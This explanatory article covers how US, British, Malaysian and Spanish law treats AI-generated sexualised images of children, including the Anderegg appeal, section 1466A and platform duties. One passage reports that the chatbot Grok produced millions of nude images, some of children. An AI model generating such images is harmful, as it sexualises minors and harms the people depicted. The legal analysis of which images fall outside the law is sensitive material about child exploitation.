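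The Code doesn't define "lascivious", so many courts use six factors from a 1986 California case, *United States v. Dost*. The factors are whether the picture focuses on the pubic area, whether the setting is sexual, whether the pose or clothing is unnatural for the child's age, how much the child is wearing, whether the child seems sexually willing, and whether the picture is meant to arouse the viewer. Lawyers still argue about the boundary. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Selig, January 2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear a case about what counts as sexually explicit conduct.

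Clothed images can meet the test. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction over videos of girls in swimwear, leotards and underwear because the camera lingered on the pubic area. The same year, Congress declared in a note to the U.S. Code that the law doesn't require nudity or a visible outline of the body through clothing. But the image must still display the pubic area lasciviously, so an adult outfit or a flirtatious expression isn't enough.

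*Knox* involved real girls. In 2003, Congress adopted a narrower definition for computer images that only look real, under which the exhibition must be "graphic or simulated". "Graphic" means that a viewer can see part of the genitals or pubic area, so an image of a clothed figure is not graphic. A prosecutor could still argue that a pose was "simulated" exhibition, a term the Code does not define.

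### Why the Supreme Court protected virtual images

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography because making it harms children and circulating it prolongs the harm. In 1996, Congress also banned images that only appeared to show a minor. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the ban, and the Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

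The government had made four arguments, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of a later appeal ruling, sets out. The first was that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the state can't ban speech for adults because a child might see it. The second was that the images encouraged people to commit abuse, but the Court found the link too remote. The government also argued that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images sold equally well. Finally, the government said that lifelike fakes would make real cases hard to prove. The Court answered that the state can't suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

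The decision did not protect obscene images or settle whether altered photographs of real children were protected. A federal appeals court later denied protection to pictures that put real children's faces on the bodies of adults having sex, according to JURIST's *The Silent Predator*.

### The 2003 obscenity statute

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which changed "appears to be" to "indistinguishable from" in the definition of child pornography. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* notes that this would again ban some images that are not obscene. That part of the Act is therefore open to the same objection that succeeded in 2002.

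The Act also created a separate offence, section 1466A of the U.S. Code, which is easier to defend constitutionally. The section, titled *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers images of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, and does not require the depicted minor to exist. JURIST mistakenly lists it among laws that involve real victims.

The main version of the offence covers images that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct and are obscene. Under the Supreme Court's *Miller* test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthily sexual) interest, and if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A second version covers images of intercourse and certain other extreme acts, and requires only that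 the image lack serious value.

A picture of a clothed child can still fall under section 1466A, because the section uses both the broader and the narrower definitions of explicit conduct. If an AI-generated video focused on a girl's body as the *Knox* videos did, a prosecutor could argue that it was a lascivious exhibition, but would also have to convince a jury that it was obscene. Prosecutors would have a weak case over most pictures of the kind Forbes described.

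### Anderegg and possession at home

In October 2023, Meta told NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a child under 16. They concede that the images in the charges show no actual child.

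When the Justice Department announced the case against Anderegg, it said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The law on possession is less simple. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession of child pornography at home, in order to protect the children used to make it. Anderegg argued that *Stanley* covered him because no children were used to make his images. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the possession charge.

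The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote for the court that two precedents, *Stanley* and *Ashcroft*, controlled the case. The government had again argued that such images help offenders groom children, normalise abuse, sustain the market and make real cases harder to prove. In 2002 the Supreme Court had left open the possibility of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government had not shown one. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

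Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should give more guidance. They raised an argument the government had not made, that if developers train image models on real abuse photographs, demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones. Thiel's study only weakly supports this, because the abuse images it found came from a broad web crawl rather than from a developer who had sought them out.

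The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain. Neither side appears to have sought a rehearing or Supreme Court review. On 10 November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) still called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it does not protect someone who posts obscene images on TikTok.

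Even the protection for possession is narrow. In *United States v. Yener*, decided in January 2026, a Florida federal court refused to dismiss a similar charge because the phone holding the images had not been in the defendant's home, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. In another case, the Justice Department (2026) reported that a jury took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had received child pornography and used AI to depict female celebrities as abused minors.

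### Newer statutes

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to share intimate images of real people, including AI-generated images, without their consent. It doesn't cover images of invented children. Platforms have 48 hours to remove the images the Act covers after a valid request.

According to the National Association of Attorneys General, at least 30 states had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI-generated images by July 2026. Alabama's law covers images "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, while California's covers images of a person who appears to be under 18. These tests set how real or how young the figure must look, but they don't determine whether a suggestive pose is explicit.

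Two federal bills would go further. The ENFORCE Act would give section 1466A convictions the same consequences as child pornography convictions, such as sex-offender registration. It passed the Senate in December 2025 but had not passed the House as of August 2026. The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act would expand the definition of "sexually explicit conduct" to include obscene depictions of clothed or unclothed figures, but it was still in committee in July. Even this bill would probably not cover most of what Forbes found, because the images would have to be obscene.

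### One picture, with different facts

Under US federal law, it is probably legal to make, post and keep a realistic AI-generated picture of an invented girl who is fully clothed and suggestively posed, if the picture does not focus on the pubic area. The table shows how different facts change the answer.

| Change to the example | Likely position under US federal law |
|---|---|
| The girl has a real child's recognisable face, but nothing else changes | Probably still not child pornography, because the picture isn't explicit |
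| The girl has a real child's face and the picture is explicit | Child pornography, and a crime to share or possess |
| The girl is invented and the picture is explicit but not obscene | Probably protected under *Ashcroft*, although the 2003 definition may cover it |
| The girl is invented and the picture is explicit and obscene | A crime to make or share, but in the Seventh Circuit not to possess at home |
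| An adult uses the original picture to persuade a child to take part in illegal sexual activity | Enticement, a crime whatever the picture shows |
| The poster offers the original picture as abuse material showing a real child | A crime, because federal law also bans offering material as child pornography |

The last two rows matter most for accounts like those Forbes found. Police who can't act on the pictures may still be able to act on what someone says in a private message or offers for sale.

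### Britain, Malaysia and Spain

British law has the broadest wording of the three. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making or sharing an "indecent" photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, so a realistic AI picture of an invented child can qualify. Parliament did not define "indecent", and juries apply recognised standards of propriety. In *R v Oliver* (2002), the Court of Appeal ranked images of erotic posing without sexual activity as the least serious for sentencing, so such images can be criminal. A suggestive picture of a clothed child could therefore be illegal in England, but the wording leaves this uncertain.

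Malaysia's Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 covers realistic depictions of a child, or of someone who appears to be a child, in sexually explicit conduct. It doesn't clearly cover pictures that are only suggestive. Karen Lai, a lawyer by training who works for a women's rights group, told Malaysiakini that it may not clearly cover wholly AI-generated images either. Malaysia's human rights commission thought the definition could be read to include them, but that only an amendment or a court ruling would make this certain. The lower house has since passed a cybercrime bill with penalties for using AI-generated content to facilitate crime.

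Spain's Penal Code treats as child pornography both realistic images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct and realistic images of a minor's sexual organs made mainly for sexual purposes. A clothed, suggestive picture doesn't clearly fit either description. An explicit image can be punished even if it has no real victim. The Spanish government's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal*, a technical report from February 2026, cites a Supreme Court judgment that the offence protects the dignity of children in general. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, based its exception for child pornography on harm to the particular children used to make it.

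### Spain's request to prosecutors

In February 2026, the Spanish government asked prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok, and used the technical report to support its request. The report identifies four possible offences: making child pornography, distributing or facilitating it, acquiring or knowingly accessing it, and spreading online content designed to promote such crimes. It also identifies a possible offence against moral integrity where an image seriously degrades a victim. A Spanish juvenile court had already applied that offence to boys who made fake nudes of their classmates.

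The report gives two grounds for holding companies liable: they provide AI tools that can produce sexual images of minors, and their recommendation systems spread the results. The second ground could apply to TikTok and Instagram even if users made the pictures elsewhere. However, corporate criminal liability in Spain generally depends on an offence by the company's managers or staff, so prosecutors would have to connect the company's own conduct to the crime, not just a user's post.

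The report also describes the images imprecisely. Its summary says that Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced more than three million nude images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, but the main text calls the same images "sexualised". It says that TikTok accounts Maldita identified were publishing child pornography, although some of the videos Maldita reported showed suggestive poses in lingerie. Under Spain's definition, that difference could determine whether there was a crime.

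The report leaves the legal assessment to prosecutors, and it is unclear whether they have opened a case against any of the three companies as a result.

### The argument over a wider law

Supporters of a wider law say the current one allows a public market in sexualised images of children. An account can attract followers with lawful pictures, sell subscriptions and direct customers to another service, and the police may have no grounds to act until someone offers explicit material. Until then, platforms decide whether to remove the account, and TikTok repeatedly cleared such accounts.

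Some also argue that realistic fakes have made the reasoning in *Ashcroft* outdated. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in that case that the government might need to restrict some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prove that abuse images showed real children. His argument for restriction has become stronger for explicit pictures, but it gives little support for restricting clothed ones, because the legality of a clothed, suggestive picture doesn't help a defendant who claims that a photograph of abuse is AI-generated.

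Opponents fear that a wider offence would be too vague. A law based on pose or clothing could cover dance photographs and swimwear advertisements. One based on viewers' responses could make a family's beach picture criminal because of a stranger's comment. A test of the creator's intent would avoid both problems, but intent is hard to prove when the account is anonymous. Limiting the offence to synthetic images would in theory exempt family photographs, but investigators would first have to determine which pictures were synthetic.

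The threat to art is real. In *Ashcroft*, the Court noted that the 1996 ban could have reached film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. Section 1466A already covers drawings, and in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review Eddie Seaton's conviction over a cartoon that showed no real person. But Seaton is a poor example of a harmless artist because the images in his case showed explicit acts with minors, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025).

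Both sides cite investigators' workload. For pictures of clothed children, the opponents have the stronger argument, because companies would have to report these pictures to NCMEC if Congress added them to the definition of child pornography.

A narrower approach would target what people do with the images. Spain already criminalises online content specifically intended to promote child pornography offences. Prosecutors can more easily prove that an account advertised abuse material than that a child's pose was too suggestive, and this approach would not put family albums at risk.

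### What a platform may remove

The First Amendment restricts the government, and Meta and TikTok are private companies, so they can refuse to host a lawful picture just as a magazine can refuse to print one. Users also agree to the platform's rules when they open an account, which the company can enforce without proving a crime.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also generally shields American platforms from liability for what users post, and for removing in good faith material they consider objectionable, even if the Constitution protects it. It doesn't shield them from federal criminal law. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and fell outside Section 230, according to JURIST. The ruling supports a platform's freedom to choose what it shows, but may also make it liable for those choices.

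Under the First Amendment, officials may ask a company such as TikTok to enforce its rules, but they may not threaten it with punishment to make it delete lawful speech.

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes duties that American law doesn't. Other EU and national laws define what content is illegal, but the Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce wider risks, including harm to minors. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that each sexualised picture of a child is illegal before asking why TikTok's recommendation system promotes such pictures. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It opened proceedings against Meta and TikTok in 2024, and in January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover Grok.

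The Act also protects users whose posts a platform removes. The platform must give reasons, respect freedom of expression when it applies its rules, and offer a way to complain. People who report content can use the same complaints system, and qualified staff must supervise its decisions. If TikTok's software alone had rejected Maldita's appeals after exactly 30 minutes, the company would have broken the supervision rule, whether or not the videos were illegal.
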